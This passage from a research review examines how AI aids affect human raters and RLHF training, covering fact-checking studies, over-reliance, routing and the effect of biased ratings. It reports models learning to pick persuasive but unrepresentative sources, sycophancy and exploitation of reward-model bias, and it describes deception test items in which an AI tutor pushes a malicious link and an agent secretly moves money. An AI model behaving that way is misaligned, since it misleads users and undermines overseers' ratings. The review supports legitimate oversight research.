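Two years earlier, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had found a similar pattern with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model then used in ChatGPT. Eighty people judged 20 claims each. Half of the claims were true, and all came from FoolMeTwice, a collection that people wrote from Wikipedia articles to fool others. The first of five groups saw only the claim. The second also saw ten retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs, while the third instead saw an explanation in which the model had read those paragraphs and said whether the claim was true. The fourth saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. The fifth saw the paragraphs and the single explanation.

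| What people saw | Accuracy when the single explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | not given |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | not given |
| Paragraphs and one explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Over all claims, people were right 73% of the time with the paragraphs, 74% with the explanation and 59% with the claim alone. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have become suspicious. A developer who looked only at the totals would miss this and choose the explanation, since people read it in less than half the time they needed for the paragraphs.

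The paragraphs raised accuracy by 14 points, much more than any display did in the DeepMind study, mostly because the comparison groups differed. People who saw only the claim were largely guessing, whereas Jain and colleagues' unaided raters could search the web. The 14 points therefore measure the value of having any evidence at all. Paid raters can usually search, so the DeepMind study is a better guide to how much it helps them to have a model do the searching.

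People who rejected a wrong explanation often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, the model labeled as false a true claim that Charles Evans Hughes, a former Chief Justice of the United States, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation gave the same two places. Such contradictions accounted for about 41% of the cases in which people who had only the explanation judged the claim correctly despite the model's wrong verdict. Readers don't have this clue when a wrong explanation is consistent, and newer models probably contradict themselves less often.

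Showing people arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance, but helped much less than a single explanation when that explanation was right. People often had to judge which side sounded stronger, and the model could make up facts for the weaker one. For a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins, the model argued in favour by repeating that he ranks third and against by stating that he ranks fifth. A reader with no other source can't tell which is right. In about 27% of cases, the model failed to argue for the wrong answer, so both sides reached the same conclusion. People could use this agreement as a sign of the truth, but it occurs only when the model doesn't follow its instructions.

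Si and colleagues conclude that adding an explanation to the paragraphs brings no benefit over the paragraphs alone, but their data are not quite conclusive. The explanations were right for 78% of the claims, and weighting the two columns accordingly gives about 77% for the combination and 73% for the paragraphs. With 16 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real gain of that size. But the gain would come from people following the model's correct verdicts more often, and they would also follow more of its wrong ones. It would also only bring people level with the model's own accuracy of 78%.

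Even plain evidence can make people overconfident. Those who saw the paragraphs were more confident than those who saw only explanations, both when they were right and when they were wrong. Developers who give more weight to confident raters' judgments should take this into account.

### Sending only the hard sentences to people

If a model is more accurate than raters overall but less accurate on some sentences, a developer can divide the work between them. Jain and colleagues accepted the fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the raters' majority vote for the other 280 sentences, about 15% of the total.

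| Who judged the 280 sentences | Accuracy on those sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| Unaided raters | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| Raters with search results and quotations | 84.5% | 91.3% |

The unaided raters beat the model by 11 points on the sentences they judged, but these were a small part of the set, so total accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. Menick and colleagues had used a similar idea to let GopherCite decline questions. When it skipped the one-third of short factual questions that its reward model scored lowest, the share of good answers among the rest rose from 80% to 90%. With routing, a person handles the items the model would skip.

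Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same data they used to measure the result, so the gain is probably a little larger than it would be on new sentences. Still, a range of thresholds below about 74% gave higher accuracy than the model alone, so the finding doesn't depend on using exactly 62%.

Routing also requires the model's confidence to be a good guide to its accuracy. It was a fairly good guide here, but routing can't catch errors the model makes confidently. Going by the published figures, the model was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that no rater judged. Those errors made up about three-quarters of the roughly 170 that remained in the whole set with the best routing. Better aids for raters can't reduce them unless the system also sends raters some of the sentences on which the model is confident.

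It is unclear whether the evidence caused the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%. The unaided judgments came from the first round and the aided ones from a later round open to all previous participants, so practice may have contributed, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. Their figures suggest that practice could account for much of the difference. In that later round, individual aided raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences. In the final round, individual raters with no aid were right on 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the second round.

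Taking a majority vote made a bigger difference than either, raising the aided raters' accuracy from 75.1% to 84.5%. A developer who can afford only one improvement on the hard sentences should probably hire more raters per sentence rather than build an evidence aid.

### What happened when raters had more practice

The final round compared four conditions on all 1,918 sentences, with about 471 people in each. People could take part in more than one condition, and many had done the task before or had worked on fact-checking for other teams. This time the search results with quotations made no significant difference on the 280 hard sentences. The fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%, compared with 74.1% for raters without aid, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

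Routing still worked, reaching 90.3% on the whole set with majority votes from unaided raters. Quotations made practically no difference (90.5%), while the fullest display reduced the figure to 88.9%, which was still better than the model alone.

The simplest explanation is that practised raters had learned to find good sources themselves, so the aid's search helped them little. Its wrong verdicts could still mislead them, and could now overturn more judgments that would have been correct. But the pool of raters may also have changed in other ways. For example, weaker raters might have dropped out between rounds. Majority-vote accuracy on the whole set was 85.8% in the final round, but it is unclear how much it had improved, because the paper gives the first-round figure as 80.6% in one place and 84.7% in another.

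Either way, a single trial with new raters can mislead a developer about whether an aid helps. A developer who had run only the second round would have adopted the quotations and expected a lasting benefit. Developers have to repeat the trial as raters gain experience and when the fact-checker changes. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now old, and a stronger model would probably find better evidence, but people would also be more accurate than the model on fewer sentences.

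### Poor sources, missing evidence and selective quotation

A program can check that a quotation is genuine, but not that its source is reliable. WebGPT answered a TruthfulQA question by quoting an unreliable source for the claim that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues had raters score the trustworthiness of references, which required difficult judgments about what counts as a good source. GopherCite accepted whatever pages Google returned. Its developers considered using a list of approved sources but argued that this would not be enough, since even Wikipedia contains errors and no list could cover every topic.

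Missing evidence is harder for a rater to notice. In Si and colleagues' study, the ten paragraphs contained everything needed to check the claim in 81.5% of cases. When something was missing, the accuracy of the model's explanations fell from 80.4% to 67.6%, and people's accuracy fell with every kind of aid. One participant accepted a false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times, despite finding only a couple of tours in the text. Finding nothing can mean that a claim is false or that the search failed, and the rater can't tell which from the display.

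Some claims are also difficult to support with a short quotation. To show that no US president was ever an AI researcher, somebody would have to check every president's occupations. A rater can reasonably call such a claim unsupported without thinking it false. The scoring in the DeepMind study counted "unsupported" as "inaccurate", so a rater who found no evidence for a true sentence and reported that was marked wrong. Developers who plan to train on the labels should record "found no evidence" separately from "found evidence against", since the first may only call for another search.

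Selective quotation can mislead even if every source is reliable and every quotation exact. Menick and colleagues give the example of an answer that cites one study and leaves out several others that failed to reproduce its result. A rater who sees only the quotation has no reason to doubt it. GopherCite's reward model also received only the quotation, not the rest of the document, so it had no better chance of detecting what was missing.

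Training can make this worse when the model that writes the answer also picks the evidence. If raters reward convincing references, the model learns to look for them. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept assumptions built into a question and find sources that fitted them. When it announced WebGPT, OpenAI predicted that citations would eventually not be enough, because a sufficiently capable model would choose sources that people find persuasive even if they don't reflect the evidence fairly.

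A separate fact-checker is less likely to defend the answer, and the one at DeepMind was meant to look for evidence on both sides, though it is not free of the problem. For each sentence, a reward model trained on people's preferences between outputs scored those with the majority verdict, and raters saw the highest-scoring one. This favours clear explanations when the verdict is right, but it may favour the most convincing mistake when the verdict is wrong, which could partly explain why the fuller displays did so much harm. Jain and colleagues didn't test this. They could do so by showing some raters a randomly chosen output with the same verdict.

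Nakano's and Menick's teams both suggest having a second model look for evidence against the answer. The debate display and Si and colleagues' two-sided explanations are simple versions of this idea, and neither made people more accurate than plain evidence did. In both, however, the same model wrote both sides, and people had to read its arguments. Neither study tried having one model collect quotations for a claim and another collect quotations against it, without either model adding arguments.

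## Over-reliance, anchoring and other errors that aids introduce

An aid that is usually right can raise raters' average accuracy and still mislead them when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues showed raters a model's reasoning and verdicts, and found this kind of harm only because they separately examined the sentences the model had misjudged.

### Splitting the items by whether the aid was right

Developers can run the same test on any aid that gives a verdict. They need reference labels, a group of raters who use the aid, and another group who judge the same items without it. They divide the items into those where the aid's verdict was right and those where it was wrong, then compare the two groups of raters in each part. Suppose an aid judges 200 answers and is right about 160 of them:

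| | Items | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid | Errors, without and with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 160 | 120 (75%) | 144 (90%) | 40 → 16 |
| Aid wrong | 40 | 24 (60%) | 16 (40%) | 16 → 24 |
| All items | 200 | 144 (72%) | 160 (80%) | 56 → 40 |

The middle row shows that errors rise by half where the aid is wrong. These errors are dangerous for training because neither the aid nor most raters catch them. A developer who saw only the bottom row would miss this increase and adopt the aid.

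The overall benefit also depends on how often the aid is right. Here raters gain 15 percentage points when the aid is right and lose 20 when it is wrong, so it helps overall only if it is right more than about 57% of the time. Its accuracy could fall that low if, for example, the developer uses it on answers from a newer model that makes different mistakes. If the aid were right 50% of the time, aided raters would be right 65% of the time and unaided raters 67.5%.

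The unaided group is essential because the items an aid gets wrong are often hard for people too. Raters who score 40% on those items with the aid may be over-relying on it, or they might have scored 40% without it. Counting how often raters accept wrong advice has the same weakness. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites two definitions of over-reliance from earlier research. Under the first, a person over-relies whenever they accept a wrong recommendation. The second also requires that the person would have chosen better alone, and only this one describes harm done by the aid.

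If there are enough items, it helps to divide the wrong verdicts further, into missed errors and false problems. Raters who trust the aid will approve a bad answer when it misses a real error, and mark down a good answer when it reports a false problem. A warning or a change to the display might fix one of these without affecting the other.

### Showing the two likeliest answers

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) ran the split test on a wider range of tasks than Jain and colleagues had. They collected 1,886 questions from nine datasets, covering expert knowledge, factual claims, long texts, and conversations in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user. About 420 lay raters from Prolific answered them, as did GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. On the eight datasets that remained after the researchers excluded one on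 which the model was nearly perfect, the model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of raters 49.9%.

They tested two aids on questions where the model was least confident. In the first, raters saw the model's two likeliest answers with a short explanation of each. In the second, the model split the question into subtasks, asked raters for help with the ones it was unsure about, and combined everything into a final answer. The table shows the accuracy of individual responses on the 122 questions in the final comparison:

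| | No aid | Two likeliest answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |
| All 122 questions | 28.4% | 38.3% | 26.3% |

When shown the two answers, raters did slightly better than the model alone, which scored 37.7%. The 17.4-point gain where the model was right was statistically significant, but the 5.3-point gain where it was wrong was not. Raters adopted a suggestion in 61% of the cases where the model was wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude from this that the display caused over-reliance.

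Their own figures don't quite support that. Accuracy did not fall on questions the model got wrong, so by the stricter definition there is no sign of over-reliance on average. But unaided raters were right on only 19.3% of those questions, so accuracy could not have fallen far. The difference between the two gains is also uncertain. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in twelve.

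Some of the suggestions in the "model wrong" row were correct. The researchers sorted questions by whether the model's most common answer was correct, but raters saw two answers. When raters adopted a suggestion on these questions, they were right 22% of the time, so the second suggestion must sometimes have been correct. Raters often missed a correct second suggestion, and on some reasoning and science questions they seemed to anchor on the first. A developer who uses such a display should at least vary the order of the suggestions.

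The display may also have made raters' mistakes more alike. Majority voting raised the accuracy of unaided raters from 28.4% to 35.2%, but that of aided raters only from 38.3% to 38.5%. Voting works when raters make different mistakes, and raters who have all read the same two suggestions are likely to share some. After voting, aided raters were only 3.3 points more accurate than unaided raters, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A trial that scores raters individually can therefore overstate how much an aid would help a developer who pools several ratings per item.

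Raters clearly over-relied on the suggestions in 15 of the 191 low-confidence questions, where both suggestions were wrong and the aided majority was wrong, although the unaided majority had been right. More than half of these questions came from one dataset of factual questions that a person can look up. Others were tedious logic puzzles or required a sense of humour, such as judging cartoon captions. Under-reliance was slightly more common. In 20 questions, the aided majority was wrong even though one of the suggestions was correct, often because raters seemed to have made up their minds while reading a long text.

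### Splitting a question into subtasks

The subtasks did not produce the same uneven gains, but they did not help on average in either row of the table. Xu and colleagues suggest that raters relied less on the model because they worked on subtasks without seeing its answers. However, they also describe an interface in which each subtask displayed the model's proposed answer, so it is unclear why the result differed. The model also wrote the final answer.

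The average hides large differences between tasks, although each task had very few questions. Subtasks raised majority-vote accuracy from 45% to 55% on factual questions that require several separate lookups, since a person can search for each fact and the model can combine them. On questions about long stories, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, but the model passed almost no subtasks to people, and the result only matched what the model scored alone. On graduate-level science questions, which required raters to weigh several pieces of specialist evidence together, accuracy fell from six right answers out of twelve (50%) to one (8.3%).

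The method answered none of the 17 questions on deception correctly. In one conversation, an AI gardening tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link. The model broke this down into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheets and payments. Rubrics carry the same risk, because a rater who checks only the listed items may never consider the most important question.

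The researchers acknowledge several limits. All the raters were lay people, and experts might do much better on the specialist questions. The researchers tested only one model, which may have seen some of the public questions during training. Combining people with the model on the full test set raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, and the study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect of that size, barely above the usual 5% rate of false positives. The "unaided" raters could use the internet and other AI tools as long as they didn't depend on them entirely, so some may have had AI help.

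### How suggested labels change the reference

The split test doesn't work for qualities such as tone, where there may be no single right answer, but a suggestion can still change what people record. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this with 410 crowd workers who labelled themes in excerpts from community discussions. In the main experiment, five people read each of 200 excerpts about health and vaccination in New York and chose from 20 labels. Some worked alone. Others saw GPT-4's suggested labels in a list, in a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted in the form.

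The majority of annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions and 81 to 87% when they had them. All five annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 8% of its labels when they worked alone and on 38% when the labels were already highlighted. The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about people's motives. The label for basing vaccine decisions on data applied to 4 excerpts without suggestions and to 19 with suggestions in a plain list.

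Annotators reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task when they had suggestions. They were no faster, though answering a question about how useful the suggestions were may have added to their time. They also failed test questions about as often as unaided annotators. Those questions used excerpts on which nearly everyone agreed, so they couldn't show whether annotators with suggestions understood harder excerpts better or worse.

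The most serious consequence is that showing annotators a model's suggestions can change how well models score when they are measured against those annotators' labels. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels with F1, which combines precision and the detection rate and is low if either is low. GPT-4's labels scored 0.47 against reference labels from unaided annotators, and the same labels scored 0.79 against those from annotators who had seen its suggestions. The score for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, whose labels were also unchanged, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison.

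Some of the added labels may have been improvements, because GPT-4 could have noticed themes that hurried workers overlooked, but we can't tell from the experiment. Even if every change was an improvement, reference labels that people chose after seeing a model's suggestions can't fairly measure how well that model matches human judgment. Checking the suggestions with a second model may not help much, because GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with unaided people. A developer needs at least a sample of labels from people who haven't seen any model's answers. The effect may be smaller among specialists, whom the study did not test.

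### Asking whether a score is reasonable

Some researchers check an automatic judge by showing people its scores and asking whether they agree. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that searches the web and writes long reports, which language models then graded. To check the grading, five people with research experience read ten of the reports, each beside a reference report. They saw the judge's score and reasoning for each criterion, 254 criteria in total, and marked them "reasonable" or "unreasonable". They chose "reasonable" in 1,238 of 1,270 cases (97.5%), which Shi and colleagues call strong evidence that the judge is reliable.

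Annotators' approval of the judge's scores is much weaker evidence that the scores are right than it looks. If the judge gives a report 7 out of 10 for depth, an annotator who would have given it 5 may still find 7 reasonable, and might have accepted 6 as well. Annotators could therefore approve nearly every score from a judge that was two points too generous on every report. They also read the judge's argument before forming their own view, which makes anchoring especially likely. Because they never gave scores of their own, nobody can calculate how far the judge's scores were from theirs, or whether the judge favoured one of the two systems. Even a small bias could matter on this benchmark, where the full system scored 53.1 and a version without its main component scored 51.2.

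The agreement between the annotators doesn't add much. All five endorsed the judge on 88.6% of the criteria, but they would have done so on about 88% if each had objected to a random 2.5%. The counts imply 32 objections across 29 criteria, so at most three criteria drew objections from more than one annotator. The paper reports an agreement of 0.95 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic that stays high when nearly all labels are the same. Fleiss' kappa for the same counts would be below 0.1. One label dominates, as with coherence in HelpSteer2, but here the low kappa reflects real disagreement, because the annotators accepted most scores but hardly ever objected to the same ones.

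Independent labels are more informative. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines how models respond when users disagree with them. An expert labelled 320 responses using the same instructions as the model judge, and a second expert labelled 100 of these without seeing either set of labels. The hardest distinction was what became of the disputed claim, for which kappa was 0.52 between the judge and the first expert and 0.54 between the two experts. These figures look much worse than 97.5%, but they show that the judge agreed with an expert about as well as a second expert did, and that the category was hard to apply.

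An endorsement check is quick and can still catch absurd scores. Researchers using one could secretly change some scores by two or three points, rewrite the reasons to match, and see how many of the altered scores annotators accept. If annotators call 90% of those reasonable too, researchers can learn almost nothing from the 97.5%.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Warnings are the easiest remedy, but there is little evidence that they are enough. In Jain and colleagues' study, wrong verdicts misled raters despite a warning. In the labelling experiment, annotators adopted most of GPT-4's suggestions even when they were told on screen that the suggestions came from AI.

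A stronger approach makes people think before they accept the aid's answer, for instance by asking them to record their own judgment first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) call such measures cognitive forcing functions and found that they significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing people an explanation of the AI's recommendation. That comparison doesn't show that people made fewer mistakes than they would have without any aid. They also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they liked and trusted it. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited most, so the method may be least effective for the raters who need it. Liu and colleagues add that forcing functions take more mental effort and can lead people to ignore good advice.

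Whatever these results show, judging first has the practical advantage of giving the developer both an unaided and a revised judgment for every item. Where reference labels exist, the developer can count how many right answers become wrong and how many wrong answers become right, which makes the split test part of ordinary rating work. However, judging first takes extra time, and raters may put less care into a first judgment that they know they can change.

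Designers can also try to reduce over-reliance by making the aid's claims easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit. An explanation that takes as much effort to check as doing the task doesn't change this calculation, which could explain why explanations have often failed to reduce over-reliance.

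Their argument implies that the better an aid is, the less reason a rater has to look for its remaining mistakes, unless checking becomes faster or mistakes cost more. To use invented figures, suppose a rater values their time at 25p a minute and loses £3 in bonus, on average, for each wrong rating. If the aid is wrong 30% of the time, a check that always finds the mistake is worth 90p, or 3.6 minutes of work. If the aid is wrong only 10% of the time, the same check is worth 30p, or 1.2 minutes. The pattern in Xu and colleagues' study is similar. Suggestions helped most when they pointed to the relevant part of a long text, which made them quick to verify. They misled raters on tedious questions, where accepting an answer saved a lot of work.

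Links to sources make answers easier to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that clickable sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones, while explanations made them rely more on both. Sources have the best result of any remedy here because they helped both when the answer was correct and when it was incorrect. However, the participants were using a model's answers, not judging them as paid raters, and a similar benefit from quotations in Jain and colleagues' study did not last once raters had more practice.

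In line with Si and colleagues' experiment, Kim and colleagues found that inconsistencies in an explanation can reduce over-reliance when people notice them. Developers could sample several outputs and show raters where they disagree, but this would reveal only mistakes that vary from sample to sample. If the model makes the same mistake every time, the outputs will agree and raters may trust them more.

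Researchers have mostly used planted wrong advice to measure over-reliance, and have less often studied whether planting it reduces over-reliance. Liu and colleagues put plausible false statements into a chatbot's answers while 77 people solved quizzes, summarised an article and planned a trip, then checked whether those statements ended up in their final work. People who relied too much tended to skip the instructions, copy whole passages and return to the chatbot repeatedly. Some doubted a false statement and asked about it, but accepted it in the end. People who relied less read the task carefully first and edited what they pasted. A developer could look for these habits in a rater's activity log, although the study shows only that they are correlated with over-reliance.

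One finding hints that raters become more careful after they see an aid make a bad error. In the translation study that used GPT-4's error marks, raters accepted a smaller share of the marks after a passage where the model had missed obvious nonsense. Some of the marks they then rejected may have been correct, so a developer who plants errors to keep raters alert should also measure how accurate raters are when the aid is right.

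The evidence on whether training reduces over-reliance is indirect. Professional translators in the Google study kept some of the false error marks, and Jain and colleagues' raters still relied too much on the fullest display after practice. Skill and practice therefore don't eliminate over-reliance. Neither study compared raters who were taught to question an aid with raters who weren't, so the effect of such training remains an open question.

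### When a person and a model beat the better of the two

A person working with AI may do worse than one of the two would alone, even without obvious over-reliance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). *AutoAnalysis* (2026), in which AI agents find and analyse new studies with little human involvement, puts the shortfall at 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The intervals overlap widely, so the larger estimate doesn't show that teams have become worse.

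Vaccaro and colleagues' average combines different results: teams did better than either member alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. This is probably because people who know the task better can tell which suggestions to accept, while weaker people who overrule a stronger AI will be wrong more often than right. The rating studies partly fit this pattern. Jain and colleagues got their gains by sending people the sentences that people judged more accurately than the model did. In the CriticGPT study, where the critic found many more bugs than contractors did, adding a contractor did not make the reviews more complete.

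Aids can still help raters. A rater who improves from 50% to 70% accuracy with help from a model that scores 75% has gained a lot, but the two together are still less accurate than the model alone. The developer then has to ask what the person adds. The person may protect against mistakes that the model makes consistently, or contribute values that a model shouldn't decide alone, and an average accuracy score may not show either benefit.

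To improve on a stronger model's accuracy, a developer has to route to people the questions that they get right and the model gets wrong. In Xu and colleagues' study, these made up 8.9% of questions, so perfect routing could have added about nine percentage points, but routing by confidence added 0.4. On the deception datasets, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, although these included the only dataset on which people were slightly more accurate than the model (83.3% against 81.7%).

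The type of problem may be a better guide. In that dataset, people caught attempts to manipulate a user into giving away information, such as a researcher's email address, while the model caught technical threats such as suspicious links. Among the factual questions, all 12 that people got right and the model got wrong needed only one lookup. The researchers noticed these patterns after seeing the results and have not yet tested whether routing by type of problem works on new questions.

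## Whether better ratings produce better models

Developers collect ratings mainly to train models, so an aid that helps raters find more errors must also lead to better models. Almost none of the experiments on aids compare a model trained on aided ratings with one trained on unaided ratings.

### The missing experiment

McAleese and colleagues showed that contractors wrote more complete reviews with CriticGPT, but they didn't train a model on the results. They said the ideal test would compare the code from two models, one trained with critiques for the contractors and one without. Because this was too expensive, they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They also said it might not, because critics can remove some human biases but may introduce others, and training could suffer if the new biases are consistent.

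A search for later work found no study that trained matched models on aided and unaided human ratings. The closest is an experiment by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The same annotators checked three similar sets of preference data, each with a different amount of help, and the researchers used the results to improve a reward model that had averaged 71.0 on several benchmarks:

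| What annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also criteria and guidance that a language model wrote for each comparison | 72.1 |
| Also search engines and language models, under a strict protocol | 74.2 |

Before the annotators started, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gap between the first two rows may not be meaningful. The 2.8-point gap between the first and last rows is harder to dismiss, but the protocol combines several aids, so we can't tell which of them helped.

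This result extends the evidence from ratings to reward models, but a better reward model doesn't guarantee a better language model. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which scores on RewardBench, one of the benchmarks they used, predicted the performance of trained models only weakly or inversely.

Other researchers have trained matched models but varied something else. Wu and colleagues compared span labels with overall preferences. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes two chat assistants built on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, one trained with human labels and one with labels that Claude generated. The two did about equally well on average. In *RLTHF* (2025), models trained on AI labels, with humans annotating only 6 to 7% of the data, beat models trained entirely on human labels.

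*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) comes closer to answering this question because it changed how people judged. The researchers taught people a rule for comparing two stretches of behaviour, then learned a reward function from their choices. When people learned to prefer the stretch with smaller departures from the best decisions, the reward function led to near-optimal behaviour more often than it did without such teaching. When they learned to prefer the stretch that had collected more reward, the results were comparatively poor. Changing raters' judgments can evidently make the trained behaviour better or worse.

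The Claude experiment shows that a large developer can afford to train two matched assistants, so the main obstacle may be the cost of the ratings. At fifty minutes per review, 10,000 reviews would take more than 8,000 hours for each version of the model. Code would suit such an experiment well because researchers could compare the finished models by running their programs against hidden tests instead of relying on raters.

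### How fewer errors can train a worse model

A made-up example shows why McAleese and colleagues worried about consistent biases. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, 35% are plainly wrong, and 5% are wrong but sound confident. Raters compare 1,000 pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer. The wrong answer is plainly wrong in 900 pairs and sounds confident in 100.

Unaided raters choose the wrong answer in 20% of pairs, at random. Aided raters never choose a plainly wrong answer, but their critic doesn't flag wrong answers that sound confident, and they prefer those in 80 of the 100 pairs that contain one. Across all 1,000 pairs, the aid cuts the error rate from 20% to 8%, so it would look like a success in a trial that measured only accuracy.

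Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two kinds of answer is the logarithm of wins divided by losses. If correct answers score 0, the reward model learns:

| | 20% random errors | 8% errors, all favouring an assured tone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer beats a plainly wrong one | 720 of 900 | 900 of 900 |
| Correct answer beats an assured wrong one | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Score of plainly wrong answers | −1.39 | far below 0 |
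| Score of assured wrong answers | −1.39 | **+1.39** |

Reinforcement learning then favours whatever scores highest, with a penalty, weighted β, for drifting from the starting model. In the ideal case, it multiplies each kind of answer's starting share by e^(score/β) and rescales the shares to add up to 100%. A smaller β means harder optimisation:

| Optimisation | Correct answers after training on random errors | Correct answers after training on biased errors | Assured wrong answers after training on biased errors |
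|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 5% |
| β = 1 | 86% | 75% | 25% |
| β = 0.5 | 96% | 43% | 57% |
| β = 0.25 | 99.7% | 4% | 96% |

Light optimisation improves the model even with the biased ratings, because the model stops giving plainly wrong answers. A developer who checked at that point would see progress. Harder optimisation replaces correct answers with confident but wrong ones. Collecting more ratings would help to average out random errors, but it would also reinforce the reward model's bias towards confident answers.

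The example assumes that the reward model can distinguish the three kinds of answer and matches the raters' choices exactly, and that random errors are equally common in all pairs. The reversal also requires raters to prefer the assured answers in more than half of the pairs where they appear. If the same 80 errors were spread over 500 such pairs, correct answers would win 84% of the time and training would favor them. So a developer needs to know both how many errors there are and how concentrated they are.

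Unaided raters also make systematic mistakes. In Hosking and colleagues' study, they missed more errors in assertive answers, so an aid might remove this kind of bias instead of creating one.

### Random and consistent errors in real training

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) removed format bias from a dataset, then added biased comparisons. Although these made up less than 1% of the data, they gave reward models a strong preference for certain formats, which language models then exploited.

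*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how RLHF makes models agree with users too readily. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), training makes a model more agreeable, to a first approximation, if the starting model's agreeable answers earn more reward on average than its other answers.

Most other evidence comes from mathematics and code, where a program or another model checks the answers instead of a human rater. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that moderate random errors in checking slowed training but did not significantly change the final result. Consistently accepting certain wrong answers did more damage. When the checker accepted answers that were only approximately right, it was passing nearly every wrong answer by about training step 50, and the model stopped improving. Another pattern of false approvals made performance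 collapse.

Random errors may still do some harm. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of wrong labels, and performance was measurably worse when 20 to 30% of labels were wrong. The two results may differ because a wrong reference answer can cause the checker to reject every correct attempt at a problem, whereas a random slip affects one attempt.

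Consistent errors don't always harm the model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, concludes that they behave much like noise if the model can't exploit them to gain reward. It also describes an experiment in which automatic judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a model worse than before training, while those with 92% or more improved it. Those figures are close to the two accuracy levels in the invented example, but here the more accurate judges produced the better model. Reducing the total number of errors is still worthwhile, provided that the remaining ones don't all reward the same fault.

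### When the critic and the answering model miss the same errors

A critic is most likely to leave a consistent bias if it fails to recognise the same errors as the model whose answers it checks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the answers contain 100 errors and neither model can recognise 20 of them. Unaided raters catch 40 of the 80 recognisable errors and 10 of the other 20. With the critic's help, they catch 72 of the 80 but only 4 of the other 20, because they search less carefully where the critic reports nothing.

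With the aid, raters catch 76 of the 100 errors instead of 50. But they now miss 16 of the errors that neither model recognises, up from 10, and these make up two-thirds of all missed errors instead of a fifth. Training will discourage the errors that raters catch but not the ones they miss.

Raters may also become more confident, because once a critic has found several real errors, they may assume that whatever it left unmarked is correct. No study appears to have measured this effect, though the translators who worked with GEMBA's marks seldom added any to segments it had left unmarked. If the developer then gives confident ratings more weight, or stops having second raters check them, the shared errors become even harder to find.

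In McAleese and colleagues' study, CriticGPT and the ChatGPT models started from the same partly trained model, or checkpoint. CriticGPT still found many of ChatGPT's errors, but the test sets couldn't show how many errors both missed.

Experiments with automatic rewards suggest that shared errors are especially harmful. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), reward errors that depended on the model's own behaviour did substantially more damage than the same number of independent errors. Rewarding wrong answers was also much worse than failing to reward right ones. One experiment in *Checking the Checkers* replaced reference answers with the model's own mistakes. Replacing 10% of the answers lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8 points.

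A critic from a different developer may still share some of these blind spots, so a sample of unaided ratings is useful too, especially for answers that the critic passed.

### Rubrics as training rewards

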